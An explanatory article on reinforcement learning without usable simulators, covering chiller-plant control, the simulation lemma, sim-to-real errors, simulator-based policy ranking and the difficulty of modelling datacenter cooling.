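# Why real-world systems rarely have usable simulators, and what that means for machine learning

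## Learning by trial and error, and what happens when there is no simulator

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trying actions and keeping those that earn more reward. In the more familiar supervised learning, people supply examples with the right answers, but in RL nobody has those answers in advance. Finding good actions by trial and error takes a great many trials, so most of the famous results come from simulators, which are programs that predict what a real system would do after each action. A trial in a simulator takes only a little computing time, and a mistake does no harm.

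Many systems that people would like to control this way have no simulator good enough to practise in. Common examples are industrial cooling plants, robots that handle cloth and robot arms that assemble unfamiliar parts. In 2019 three researchers at Google Brain and DeepMind argued that, without such a simulator, a learning algorithm has to train on the real machine, using real data and few trials, and take safety into account from the start.

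### A cooling plant as a learning problem

A chiller plant makes the cold water that cools the air in a large building. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) used an RL program to control two such plants, one on a university campus and one in a complex with shops, apartments and a clinic. Their set-up is a convenient example for learning the vocabulary of RL.

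Every five minutes the program receives the *state* of the plant, here fifty sensor readings such as temperatures, water flow and which machines are on. It responds with an *action*, a set of twelve values. Some switch equipment on or off, and others are setpoints, which are targets, such as a water temperature, that a lower-level controller maintains. The *reward* is the negative of the energy the plant used in those five minutes, so using less energy gives a higher reward. The *transition* is the step from one state to the next. It depends on the action, but also on the machinery, the weather, the building's heat load and the building management system, which runs safety checks and may alter an action before passing it on. The *policy* is the rule by which the program picks its next action from what it observes, and learning means improving that rule.

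In symbols, a policy π maps a state s to an action a, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, … are the successive rewards and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The sum includes later rewards because the action that uses the least energy now may increase energy use an hour later. Researchers call this setup a Markov decision process. Luo and colleagues set γ to 1 and cut the sum off after a fixed look-ahead, partly because facility managers find a fixed horizon easier to understand than discounting. They also acknowledge that they use "state" loosely. Strictly, a state contains everything relevant to what happens next, and fifty sensors do not capture all of that.

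Each plant already had a controller that followed hand-written rules. RL researchers use the term *behaviour policy* for the existing controller or human operator whose actions are recorded in the logs. Luo and colleagues trained their program on the old controllers' logs, let it run the plant, and retrained it every day on all the data so far. On a fraction of the steps, the program favoured actions whose effects it could not yet predict well. Taking actions in order to learn their effects is called *exploration*. Compared with the old rules, the program reduced energy use by about 9% on the campus and 13% in the commercial building.

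Google's datacenters are a better-known case of machine-learned cooling, but the evidence that they used RL is weaker. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the two chiller plants as RL but leaves out Google's datacenters because no public primary source shows that they used an RL controller rather than predictive control.

### What a simulator provides

The two trials could gather data only as fast as the plants ran, and a month of operation yields about ten thousand examples. A simulator replaces the plant with a program that computes the next state, so the speed depends on the hardware. The program can run faster than real time, in thousands of copies at once. A researcher can also restore exactly the same state and try a different action. Conditions at a real plant never repeat exactly, so Luo and colleagues had to alternate days between their own controller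 and the old one to give both roughly similar weather. Testing a bad setpoint in a simulator also doesn't put a real clinic's cooling at risk.

OpenAI's robot hand shows how much practice simulation makes possible. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a policy to turn the faces of the cube with a five-fingered hand. The policy learned only the handling, and an ordinary solver program worked out which faces to turn. They used 920 machines with 32 processor cores each and accumulated roughly 13 thousand years of experience over several months, during which they kept changing the simulator and the network. They chose simulation because that much data is hard and expensive to get from a physical robot. Their physical hand also wore out, and they enlarged a wrist pulley to make a tendon last more than three times as long, whereas dropping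 the cube in the simulator only reduced the reward by 20 points.

The policy then ran on the real hand with no further training, which researchers call zero-shot transfer. In six of ten trials, the best version completed the equivalent of solving a cube that needs 15 face rotations. In two of the ten, it completed the equivalent of the worst case, which needs 26. These trials used sensors inside the cube to measure the angles of the faces. With cameras alone, it never completed the full 26-rotation sequence.

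Some systems suit simulation much better than a Rubik's cube does. The rules of a board game are an exact simulator, so a program that practises Go against itself plays the same game it will play in a match. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) lists backgammon, Go, Atari video games and poker among the field's most renowned achievements. A computer can reproduce the rules of all four perfectly.

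Walking robots are the main physical success. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) trained humanoids to walk on rough terrain, under random pushes, in 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card that simulated thousands of robots at once. The method also produced policies that worked on real robots. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues describe the usual routine as a loop in which researchers train a policy, try it on the robot, find and correct an error in the simulator, and train again. The loop has to run several times, so training speed matters. By November 2026, *XMimic and XSoma* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) had cut the training time for rough terrain to 46 seconds on four datacenter-class graphics processors, not counting start-up. Bohlinger and Peters have so far tested those policies only in simulation.

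### The 2019 argument

*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) starts from the contrast between such successes and the slow uptake of RL elsewhere. It says "there is rarely a good simulator" for systems ranging from thermostats to self-driving cars, or for software such as recommender systems. Its introduction gives the reasoning in one short passage, which can be broken into the following steps.

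1. Some systems are too complex to model properly. The examples are datacenter cooling plants and tasks with deformable objects.
2. Other systems are too varied. The same robot arm may have to assemble arbitrary objects, and modelling each case would be impractical.
3. With no simulator available, a program must learn from data that the real system produces.
4. All acting and exploring must also happen on the real system.
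5. Engineers therefore cannot simply collect massive datasets.
6. Nor can they ignore safety during training.

The rest of the paper explains the last two steps. Real systems are often slow, with some allowing one decision an hour and others one every several months. Often only one instance exists, so running thousands of copies is impossible. Because careless experiments can do harm, operators also keep exploration within narrow limits, so the logs, already short, also lack variety. Almost any physical system can damage itself or its surroundings, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues did not want the learned policy to rely on a backup controller that takes over when something goes wrong.

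Steps 1 and 2 are empirical claims about what engineers could model in 2019 and at what price, and the paper supports them with examples rather than measurements. Better physics software or cheaper ways of building models could make either claim false for a particular system. Some simulators also existed already. Moriyama, De Magistris and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization*, had trained an RL controller for a datacenter simulated in EnergyPlus, an open-source program for modelling buildings. In simulation, it beat the program's built-in controller by 22%. The premise should therefore be that no *usable* simulator exists, meaning one that is accurate for the actions the learner will try, fast, adjustable to the real system and affordable. For buildings, price alone can rule a simulator out. Luo and colleagues thought an EnergyPlus model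 was possible, but hard to justify for an older building that didn't already have one, unless its owner was planning a major equipment upgrade anyway.

When a system is too complex to model properly, that does not always mean a policy must learn on the real system. In work on the Rubik's cube from the same year, Akkaya and colleagues wrote that "there is no way we can accurately capture the object in simulation". They built a rough model, made no attempt to match it to the real cube's behaviour, and trained a policy across a wide range of randomised versions instead. The policy still transferred to the real cube, though imperfectly. An inaccurate simulator can therefore be good enough for some tasks, but which ones is again an empirical question.

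A program without a good simulator may have only an inaccurate one to practise in, or it may be unable to gather new observations and have to learn from old ones, which is called offline RL. François-Lavet and colleagues had already distinguished these two cases and noted that they can occur together. Learning from old logs is the first challenge on the 2019 list. So "all acting and exploring" in step 4 is best read as a claim about new experience, since records of a plant's past operation are available without any exploring.

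Step 5, the shortage of data, is based on the observation that there is often only one instance of the system. That describes a chiller plant well, but it fits less well for a robot arm sold by the thousand, if the owners are willing to pool their records. Technical progress since 2019 has affected step 6 the least. When a program explores on a real machine, its actions have real effects, though how much harm they can do depends on the machine and on the checks between the program and the equipment.

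### Putting the difficulties into a simulator

The 2019 paper listed nine challenges of real-world RL but measured none of them. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) set out to measure eight of them, leaving out the question of how to explain a policy to its operators. They used four standard simulated tasks rather than a real system. In these tasks, a program swings up a pole on a cart or makes a two-legged, four-legged or humanoid figure walk. They made the tasks harder by controlled amounts and published the modified versions as a set of test tasks, the realworldrl-suite.

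In the study's "easy" combination, actions and observations each arrive three steps late and rewards ten steps late. There is a little random noise, each sensor has a 1% chance of sticking or dropping out for a step, ten meaningless numbers are added to the real readings, and one property of the cart-pole or the walking figure, such as the length of a limb, changes slightly between attempts. The algorithms still came close to their best scores when they faced any one of these problems alone, but not when they faced all of them together. The table gives the mean scores, out of a maximum of 1,000, for D4PG, one of the two leading algorithms in the study.

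| Task | No added difficulty | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| Two-legged walker | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Four-legged walker | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Humanoid | 934 | 103 | 1 | 1 |

The other algorithm, DMPO, fell from 788 to about 1 on the humanoid at the easy level already.

A test like this isolates causes well because the two tasks differ only in the difficulties the researchers added. Those difficulties therefore caused the drop, and the comparison shows that small difficulties compound. Nobody could run this experiment on a chiller plant, because there is no second plant without delays and faulty sensors to compare it with.

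However, these scores, including the 103 for the humanoid, do not predict performance on real systems. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues chose the size of each delay and disturbance by observing how their algorithms performed, rather than by measuring a particular machine. An algorithm that mastered the whole suite could still fail on a fault missing from it. The algorithms also had 30,000 attempts at each task. At the usual 1,000 steps per attempt, that is 30 million steps, which a chiller plant producing 10,000 examples a month would need 250 years to supply. The combined tasks omit safety limits, so nothing restricts how often the simulated humanoid falls. The study provides no evidence about steps 1 and 2 of the 2019 argument, because all four tasks already had fast simulators.

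## How errors in a simulator turn into failures of the trained policy

In the 2020 tests, the algorithms were trained and tested in the same simulator, which included the added difficulties. But when engineers train a policy in simulation for use on a real machine, the simulator's predictions differ from what the machine does, a difference roboticists call the reality gap. Even a small gap can have large effects, because a policy acts many times in a row and each wrong prediction changes the state from which the next one starts.

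### How small errors add up

The *value* of a policy is its expected discounted sum of rewards. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, bounds how far a policy's value in a simulator can be from its value on the real system. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives a version with a short proof.

Suppose the same policy runs on the real system and in a simulator. The real system moves from state s to state s′ with probability p(s′ | s), and the simulator uses p̂(s′ | s) instead. Suppose also that every reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the simulator gets the rewards right. For each state, the total error is the sum of the absolute differences between p and p̂ over all possible next states. Let ε be the largest such total. Probability missing from one next state must appear at another, so the sum counts it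 twice. If ε = 0.01, the simulator therefore misplaces at most half a percent of the probability at each step.

1. The value of a state is the reward there plus the discounted average value of the next state: V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ p(s′ | s) V(s′). The simulated value V̂ follows the same rule with p̂.
2. Subtracting V̂ from V cancels the reward and leaves V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ (p − p̂) V(s′) + γ Σ p̂ (V(s′) − V̂(s′)).
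3. The sum with p − p̂ is the cost of one wrong prediction. No state is worth less than 0 or more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). At worst, the simulator moves a probability of ε/2 between a worthless state and the best possible one, which costs γε/(2(1−γ)).
4. The sum with V − V̂ averages the same kind of difference one step later. If D is the largest difference at any state, this sum adds at most γD.
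5. Therefore D ≤ γε/(2(1−γ)) + γD, and solving for D gives D ≤ γε/(2(1−γ)²).

The factor 1/(1−γ) appears twice because the simulator can make a wrong prediction at every step, and each wrong prediction can affect all later rewards.

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.0099/0.0002 = 49.5, on a scale whose maximum is 100. A simulator that assigns 99.5% of the probability correctly at every step could therefore give an estimate of a policy's value that is off by half the scale. The bound is this large mainly because of the long look-ahead. With γ = 0.9, which makes rewards count for little after a few dozen steps, the same ε gives a bound of 0.45 on a scale up to 10. With γ = 0.999, the bound is 4,995 on a scale up to 1,000, which is larger than any possible error.

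Lobel and Parr show that the formula overstates the possible error, because it lets the simulator misplace another half percent of the total probability at every step, even after much of it has already been misplaced. They calculate the exact worst case as 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−ε/2)), which is about 33.1 in the example. A simple machine that earns 1 per step for as long as it runs can reach this worst case. In the simulator it runs forever, so its value is 100, but the real machine has a 0.5% chance of breaking down permanently at each step, so its value is 66.9.

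Real errors are often milder than this. Most mistakes don't lead to a permanent breakdown, and a policy that reads its sensors at every step can correct for a temperature that came out slightly higher than predicted. The bound also uses the largest error at any state, including states that the policy never reaches. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that averages the error over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs in the simulator. ε also doesn't depend on how far apart two outcomes are. If a simulator always predicts 20.1 °C and the real reading is always 20.0 °C, ε is 2, its maximum, although this error would affect few policies.

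### Why training finds the errors

The lemma applies to any fixed policy, but it does not account for how the policy was chosen. Training in the simulator selects policies for high simulated reward. Some policies score highly because they are good and others because the simulator's errors inflate their reward, and training cannot distinguish between them using simulated reward alone.

Suppose ten policies all have a real value of 50, and the simulator scores each at either 40 or 60 with equal chance. Its scores are correct on average, but the highest of the ten is almost certain to be 60, so the chosen policy looks ten points better than it is. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimisation bias. They show that it makes the chosen policy's simulated score too high on average,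 even when the errors in the simulator's settings are as often pessimistic as optimistic. They also warn that a policy that exploits a modelling error can damage a robot.

Lobel and Parr show that a policy chosen in a simulator can fall short of the best one by up to twice the value error, because the simulator may overestimate the value of the chosen policy and underestimate the value of the truly best one. In the example with an exact worst case of 33.1, that is a loss of up to 66.2 points out of 100.

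Some of the physics errors that searches have exploited are quite specific. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects cases from evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly vary the candidates with the highest scores. In one, researchers were evolving simulated creatures that could jump. When the simulator computed motion in large time steps, a creature's body could end up below the ground, and the collision code would then apply a force to push it out. Some creatures evolved to trigger this force repeatedly, and the resulting vibration moved them quickly across the ground without any effort of their own. In the same simulator, a simple method of computing motion worked well for typical movements, but swimming creatures evolved to gain free energy from its errors.

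Contact is still a weak point of robotics simulators. *ConCent* (2026) reports that RL in simulation often exploits unrealistic kinds of contact and so produces policies that fail on the real robot. A low average error over ordinary operation therefore doesn't show that a simulator is good enough for training, because a policy can learn to rely mainly on a contact error that rarely matters in normal motion.

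### Four conditions for a usable simulator

A usable simulator has to meet four conditions, and each can fail in its own way.

- It is accurate for the actions the learner will try. Early in training these include actions that no sensible operator would choose, so a model can reproduce a plant's normal operation and still fail here.
- It is fast enough for the number of trials the learner needs. Speed often costs accuracy. As Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, point out, the popular physics engines PhysX and MuJoCo do not guarantee that a step ends without two objects overlapping, though methods with such a guarantee exist.
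- Engineers can adjust it to the real system from measurements they have. A simulator may have a setting for the friction of every surface, but the setting is of little use if nobody can measure that friction.
- It is affordable for each system it must cover, which Luo and colleagues doubted for older buildings.

A simulator can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns a short video of a room into a simulated scene in which a robot arm can move objects. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work and usually less than an hour in total, so building one for each room is practical. The physics gets much less attention. The contact settings are the simulation software's defaults, and users estimate the objects' masses. Jain and colleagues say that soft bodies and complex contact remain difficult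 for current simulators. The same scene may therefore be adequate for moving a cup but not for folding a towel.

How much accuracy is enough also depends on the training method, as OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand showed.

### Repairs and what they need from the real system

The most direct repair is calibration, adjusting a simulator's settings until it reproduces measurements of the real system. *X2Real* (2026), which presents a simulated test suite for robot arms, tuned the low-level control settings until real and simulated arms given the same commands stayed within millimetres of each other. This requires recordings from the real arm, and *Rethinking Sim2Real* (2022) notes that corrections fitted to one set of motions may not hold over a wider range. When they don't, engineers have to collect data, update the simulator, retrain and test several times. The paper also found that robot navigation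 policies transferred better from a simpler simulator, which left out the low-level physics and used a small amount of real data to model the noise in the robot's movement.

Calibration also can't add a physical effect that the model leaves out. In *PGDG* (2026), a two-armed robot handled cardboard objects that its simulator had treated as rigid. Real cardboard compresses and its edges round off, which lowered the effective friction, and unexpected slipping was the main cause of failure in all the real tasks. A better friction value would help with some of this, but a rigid model can't represent a crushed edge. Some missing effects are simple enough to add. *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that static friction, the resistance a part must overcome before it starts to move, strongly affects transfer, and proposed including it in training.

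Since no calibration removes every error, some researchers concentrate on the errors that matter most. ConCent uses a single real demonstration to fit the contact between robot and object, then keeps the policy close to that kind of contact during training, though the simulator may be wrong about much else. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to training the simulator itself. It argues that the simulation lemma cannot be tightened much, so progress has to come from training simulators to reduce the errors that change a policy's value.

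In domain randomisation, the method behind that robot hand, engineers train one policy over many simulator settings and maximise its average reward, rather than calibrating the simulator to find the right settings. A policy that exploits an error present in only one version gains little, because the trick fails in the others. Muratore and colleagues trained policies this way for two laboratory machines, one that balances a ball on a plate and one that balances a pole on a cart. Both policies worked on the real machines without any real training data.

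Someone randomising the simulator must still know which properties to vary and how widely. Randomising does not help if the real friction lies outside the chosen range, or if every version of the simulator shares the same faulty collision code. It also lowers performance. Muratore and colleagues illustrate this with a person in a catapult who is on either Mars or Venus, doesn't know which, and wants to fly as low as possible. The two planets have different gravity and different springs, so the best single spring setting is a compromise. If the person estimates the odds from a handful of earlier trips, an unlucky run of Mars landings will push the setting too far towards Mars. Trying more versions reduces this sampling error, and Muratore and colleagues use an estimate of the error to decide when to stop training.

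Another option is to train for the worst case. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe this as a game between the policy, which maximises its value, and an opponent that at each step picks the transition rule from a given set that is worst for the policy. This suits systems where a rare failure does serious harm. But engineers must choose a set wide enough to include the real system without making it so wide that training prepares the policy for conditions that never occur and leaves it performing poorly in those that do.

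The remaining standard repair is to fine-tune the policy on the real system. *ReDex* (2026) starts with robot-hand policies trained by RL in simulation. It then trains a new policy that also responds to force, using data from physical corrections to individual fingers while the original policy controls the rest of the hand. Fine-tuning can correct for effects that nobody thought to simulate, including wear. It requires real trials, with their cost and risk, but a policy that already partly works should need far fewer of them than one trained from scratch.

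All of these methods weaken the third step of the 2019 argument, that learning must use data from the real system, but they don't remove it. Instead of a large amount of real experience, they need measurements, plausible ranges or a few trials. Whether even these are practical to obtain depends on the system.

### Ranking policies instead of training them

A simulator can be less accurate if it is used only to compare finished policies rather than to train them. A laboratory may use one for this because tests on real robots are slow and hard to repeat exactly. An error that lowers every policy's score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged. Even when the errors differ, two policies keep their order if their real values differ by more than twice the largest error in their simulated values. Choosing among five or ten finished policies also involves far less searching than a training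 run, so there is less chance of selecting a policy that scores well because of the simulator's errors.

Jain and colleagues tested this for robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction. They built six scenes in reality and in PolaRiS, and ran each policy 20 times on the real robot and 50 times in simulation. The correlation between real and simulated scores averaged 0.9, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, and the lowest for any scene was 0.81. They also measured how serious the ranking mistakes were. For each policy, they took the largest real performance gap between it and any policy that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it, then averaged these gaps. PolaRiS did best among the methods they compared on this measure too.

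The agreement depended on a short period of extra training, which Jain and colleagues gave every policy using about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes and tasks. Without it, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately. A separate experiment with real physics and simulated images suggested that the images were the main problem. On Libero, a popular simulated benchmark, nearly all the policies succeeded 90 to 95% of the time, although their real performance ranged from poor to good. An open-source learned simulator also ranked the policies badly in that study, but a newer one, *RoboWorld* (2026), reached a correlation of 0.989 with a large real-robot leaderboard.

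*YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) gives the clearest example of a simulator that ranked policies well even though its success rates were too inaccurate to use as forecasts. Those rates were wrong by 31 percentage points on average, but the simulator picked the better of two policies in eight of nine combinations of scene and task. All nine comparisons used the same two policies, so they are weaker evidence than nine independent comparisons would be.

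Other studies found less agreement. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026), the rankings of five versions of robot policies in the SimplerEnv simulator and in real tests had a Kendall's τ of 0.60, which means that eight of the ten pairs were in the right order if there were no ties. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) compared nine models on RoboDojo, a benchmark with both simulated and real tasks, and found rank correlations between 0.18 and 0.58, depending on the measure. Agreement was worst on tasks with precise alignment or complex contact, such as inserting tubes and hanging mugs. Noise may explain part of the disagreement, because eight of the nine models succeeded in fewer than 5% of their real attempts and only three percentage points separated the second from the seventh, so a few lucky trials could reorder them. Zhou and colleagues obtained a higher rank correlation, 0.81, for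 eight models on seven RoboDojo tasks.

Zhou and colleagues also traced one wrong ranking of policies to a single fault in the physics engine, PhysX. In a simulated task, a robot placed a can correctly in a basket, and the can then shot out at 22 metres per second. PhysX had ignored some very small triangles in the basket's thin wall when it calculated distances. It therefore computed an overlap of about two centimetres between objects that were not touching, and removed the overlap within one four-millisecond step. The benchmark counted the episode as the policy's failure. Correcting the threshold responsible raised one model's successes on five container tasks from 89 to 98 out of 100 and hardly changed its results on 39 other tasks. The corrected engine ranked five models in the same order as tests on a real robot, while the original engine had put a different model first. The fault changed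 the ranking because, unlike an error shared by all policies, it affected some more than others.

A few real trials can reveal a simulator's biases. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) pairs each real trial with a simulated trial of the same task, uses the differences to estimate the simulator's bias, and corrects the results of a much larger number of simulated trials. This gives a confidence interval for the policy's real performance, which the correlation between simulated and real results cannot provide on its own.

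The extra tolerance disappears when developers tune their policies to the simulated score, because tuning again searches for whatever the simulator rewards. For a model trained only on real data, X2Real's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with real ones. Its developers warn that a policy can come to fit a particular test set-up and, in the extreme, memorise its scenes, so they keep the training scenes separate from the test scenes. The best policy they tested succeeded in 53.9% of attempts under conditions like those in its training data and 34.3% under unfamiliar ones.

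## Why datacenter cooling plants are hard to simulate

Most of the physics of datacenter cooling has long been well understood, but particular stages in moving heat from the servers to the outside air are hard to simulate. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues gave datacenter cooling as one of their two examples of systems too complex to model properly. Engineers have since built several simulators of cooling plants, and Meta controls real datacenters with a policy it trained in simulation.

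### From the server to the weather

Nearly all the electricity a server uses becomes heat, and its fans blow air through it to carry the heat away. The air warms by P/(c × m) degrees, where P is the server's power, m is the mass of air passing through each second, and c is the energy needed to warm a kilogram of air by one degree. Engineers call this kind of equation an energy balance, because the heat leaving one place equals the heat arriving in another. It is reliable as long as the flow is known.

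The airflow through a server usually isn't known. *Kalibre* (Wang, Tan et al., 2020) explains that it depends on the server's shape and on how its internal fans respond to load. Hardware specifications often omit it, and measuring it at thousands of servers would take an enormous amount of work, so engineers estimate it. If the air actually warms by 12°C but the estimated flow is 50% too high, the model predicts a rise of only 8°C.

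Server racks stand in rows, with cold air arriving in one aisle and hot air leaving in the next. Predicting how the air moves between them takes computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which divides the room into small cells and solves the equations of fluid motion in each one. The result depends on local details. A gap between two racks can let hot air flow back to the cold side, and every server's fans affect its neighbours. The heat sources also move. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu et al., 2025) cites frequent changes in server load and server location as a main reason that server-room temperatures are so complex.

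Next, the hot air passes through an air handler, where it warms a stream of chilled water. The energy balance is again simple, but the amount of heat transferred depends on the condition of the heat exchanger. As deposits build up on its surfaces (fouling), they let less heat through. Operators notice this only indirectly, as a slow change in temperatures and flows.

Pumps circulate the chilled water. A pump's flow is proportional to its speed, and its power to the cube of its speed, so reducing the flow by a fifth roughly halves the power. The relationship is more complicated when several pumps run in parallel. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) adds a correction because each pump moves less water when more pumps than chillers are running.

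In the chiller, heat from the water evaporates a refrigerant. A compressor raises the refrigerant's pressure, and the refrigerant then condenses, passing the water's heat and the compressor's energy to a second water loop. Compressors differ in how much power they need, so Chervonyi and colleagues calculate it using a formula with four constants that engineers fit to measurements of each chiller.

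The second loop runs through a cooling tower, where fans blow outside air over the water, evaporating some of it. Evaporation can't cool the water below the wet-bulb temperature, which is the reading on a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth and is higher in humid air. In Chervonyi and colleagues' formula, the tower cools the water part of the way from its arrival temperature to the wet-bulb temperature. How far it cools depends on the pump and fan speeds and on three more constants that have to be estimated from data.

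The stages also depend on each other. Colder chilled water absorbs more heat per litre, so the pumps can run more slowly, but the chiller has to work harder. The cheapest combination of settings changes with the weather and the server load, and a policy trained in a simulator can find it only if the simulator models both sides of each trade-off accurately.

Finally, the fitted constants are only as accurate as the sensors, which drift over time. If a hot-aisle sensor drifts until it reads a degree too high, an engineer who recalibrates the model to it will underestimate the airflow through the servers.

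### Joining the equations into one simulator

Chervonyi and colleagues at DeepMind combined these formulas into a simulator of a whole chilled-water plant. It is "semi-analytical" because it uses formulas for the chillers, towers and pumps, while COMSOL, a commercial physics program, computes how water and heat move through the pipes. A policy can control eight settings in the simulator, including the number of running chillers and the temperature of the water leaving them.

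When compared with data from a large commercial plant in the United States, the formulas for water flow and for pump and fan power followed the measurements closely. The chiller formula reproduced the rises and falls in power but not the exact values. Matching those would have required tuning its four constants.

Chervonyi and colleagues checked the whole simulator less strictly. As expected, switching on more chillers or towers lowered the temperatures, and warmer weather raised the compressor's power. The simulator also reproduced a pattern that plant operators know from experience: one chiller uses the least energy at low load, but two use less than one at high load, even when one could handle the load. The researchers describe the match with the real plant as quantitative, but their simulated graph plots power against outdoor temperature and the real one plots it against load. The comparison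 shows that the switch from one chiller to two occurs in the simulator, but it is weaker evidence that the switch occurs at the right point.

The simulator is also slow, taking about ten seconds to compute a step that represents five minutes, only 30 times faster than the plant itself. A single copy of the simulator would take more than nine years to run the 30 million steps that the algorithms had in the 2020 tests. Chervonyi and colleagues therefore tried RL only on small problems, in which a policy chose the number of chillers or the chiller temperature and each attempt lasted ten steps. One of the three algorithms, DMPO, found the best policy in all four problems. The researchers also defined a task with all eight settings but reported no results for it, and they left transfer to a real plant for future work.

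### Calibrating the airflow in a hall

Wang and colleagues, from Nanyang Technological University and Alibaba, studied the airflow between racks in two halls in daily use, each with thousands of servers. An expert had built CFD models of the halls with ten million cells. When the models used estimated server airflows, their temperatures were off by 3 to 6°C. That error matters because the air reaching servers typically has to stay within a band about 10°C wide.

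Trying different airflows until the model matches the sensors can be slow. One run of a model took about 26 minutes on 32 processor cores, and a standard search method still had errors of 2.6 and 3.5°C after about 130 runs.

Wang and colleagues' method, Kalibre, repeats four steps and does most of its searching in a small neural network that imitates the CFD model.

1. Run the CFD model with the current airflows, and train the network to give the same temperatures at the sensor positions.
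2. Freeze the network's other weights and adjust the airflows until its temperatures match the real sensors.
3. Enter the new airflows into the CFD model.
4. Run the CFD model, compare it with the sensors, and keep the airflows if the error has fallen.

The network can learn from very few CFD runs because it has some physics built in. One part computes the temperature of the air supplied by the cooling units, and another uses the energy balance above to add the heat from the servers. Both parts give more weight to nearby equipment. When Wang and colleagues trained the network on 5% of their examples, its average error was 0.69°C, compared with 2.11°C for an ordinary network.

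The table gives the average error at the sensors in each hall.

| Method | Hall A | Hall B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard search, about 130 CFD runs | 3.49°C | 2.61°C |
| Manual calibration by an expert | 1.32°C | 1.10°C |
| Kalibre, about 5 hours | 0.81°C | 0.75°C |
| Kalibre, about 7.5 hours | 0.76°C | 0.59°C |

Kalibre fits the airflows to one set of readings from a single moment and computes these errors from the same readings. The errors therefore show how well the model can reproduce a state that engineers have already measured, but not how accurately it would predict temperatures after a setpoint change, which is what a learner needs to know. There were also only tens of sensors for thousands of servers. Servers of the same type generally pass similar amounts of air, which reduces the number of unknowns, but several different sets of airflows may still fit the readings equally well and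 lead to different predictions.

Even a perfectly calibrated CFD model would be too slow for RL. At 26 minutes each, 10,000 trials would take six months, and each run gives only the room's steady state. Wang and colleagues intended the model for operators checking a planned change, which takes far fewer runs.

### Why a calibrated model goes out of date

Kalibre's airflow values apply only to the time when the readings were taken. How quickly they become wrong depends on what changes. Server load changes within minutes, so a model has to take it as an input and predict how the servers' fans will respond. Fouling and wear develop over weeks or months, so regular recalibration can account for them. But if technicians install a new row of racks, the model's geometry is wrong, and adjusting its existing constants won't fully correct that.

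*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes updating the simulator continuously. Its digital twin, a simulator of one particular installation, receives live sensor data and keeps re-estimating its constants to fit recent readings. The twin can then track changes as the equipment ages, and engineers can use it to retrain policies or test an action before the plant carries it out.

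Zhang and colleagues built such a twin of a real datacenter in the building simulator EnergyPlus and calibrated it with historical data. Its average errors ranged from 0.5% for the temperature of the returning chilled water to 2.9% for pump power. Policies trained in the twin used 3.08% less energy than the usual rules when they controlled only the air handlers, and 4.09% less when they also set the chilled-water temperature. The researchers calculated both savings in the twin, not in the datacenter.

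The second policy consistently chose colder chilled water than the rules did. The historical data probably contain little operation at those temperatures, because the plant ran under rule-based control, so the twin may be less accurate there than its small calibration errors suggest. The extra saving from controlling the water, about one percentage point, is also smaller than the twin's average error of 1.86% in total plant power, though errors that affect both policies equally would cancel. Updating the twin would help once the plant ran at the new settings, because the sensors would then record how it behaves there.

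### Meta's simulator-trained controller

Meta has the best evidence that a simulator can be good enough. Most of its older datacenters are cooled with outside air, which passes through filters and, when necessary, a mist of water before large fans push it down to the servers. To train a policy, Meta's engineers chose a simulator of intermediate detail, which solves heat-balance equations for a whole room or a row of racks. A CFD model would have been too slow, and a purely statistical one might have failed in conditions missing from the records. They built the simulator from the building's geometry, materials, equipment and control rules, and used it to predict the temperature of the incoming air without fitting it to sensor data.

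They then tested it on a severe winter storm in Texas in February 2021, when the outdoor temperature fell to −19°C. The simulator started from the conditions at midnight on 7 February and ran for 15 days. It received the outside conditions, the server load and the setpoints for temperature and airflow, but no other readings from the plant. Its predictions of the temperature of the air entering the hall were off by 0.3°C on average. On 24 random dates in 2021, the average error was 0.7°C.

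This test is much more demanding than Kalibre's because the simulator had to predict the plant's behavior during two weeks of unusual weather that it hadn't been fitted to. However, the plant's own controller holds the incoming air near a set temperature, so even a rough model that includes the controller should come fairly close. The simulator also reproduced how the controller mixed hot and cold air, which is harder. But neither average error covers the temperatures in the aisles, where the servers take in their air.

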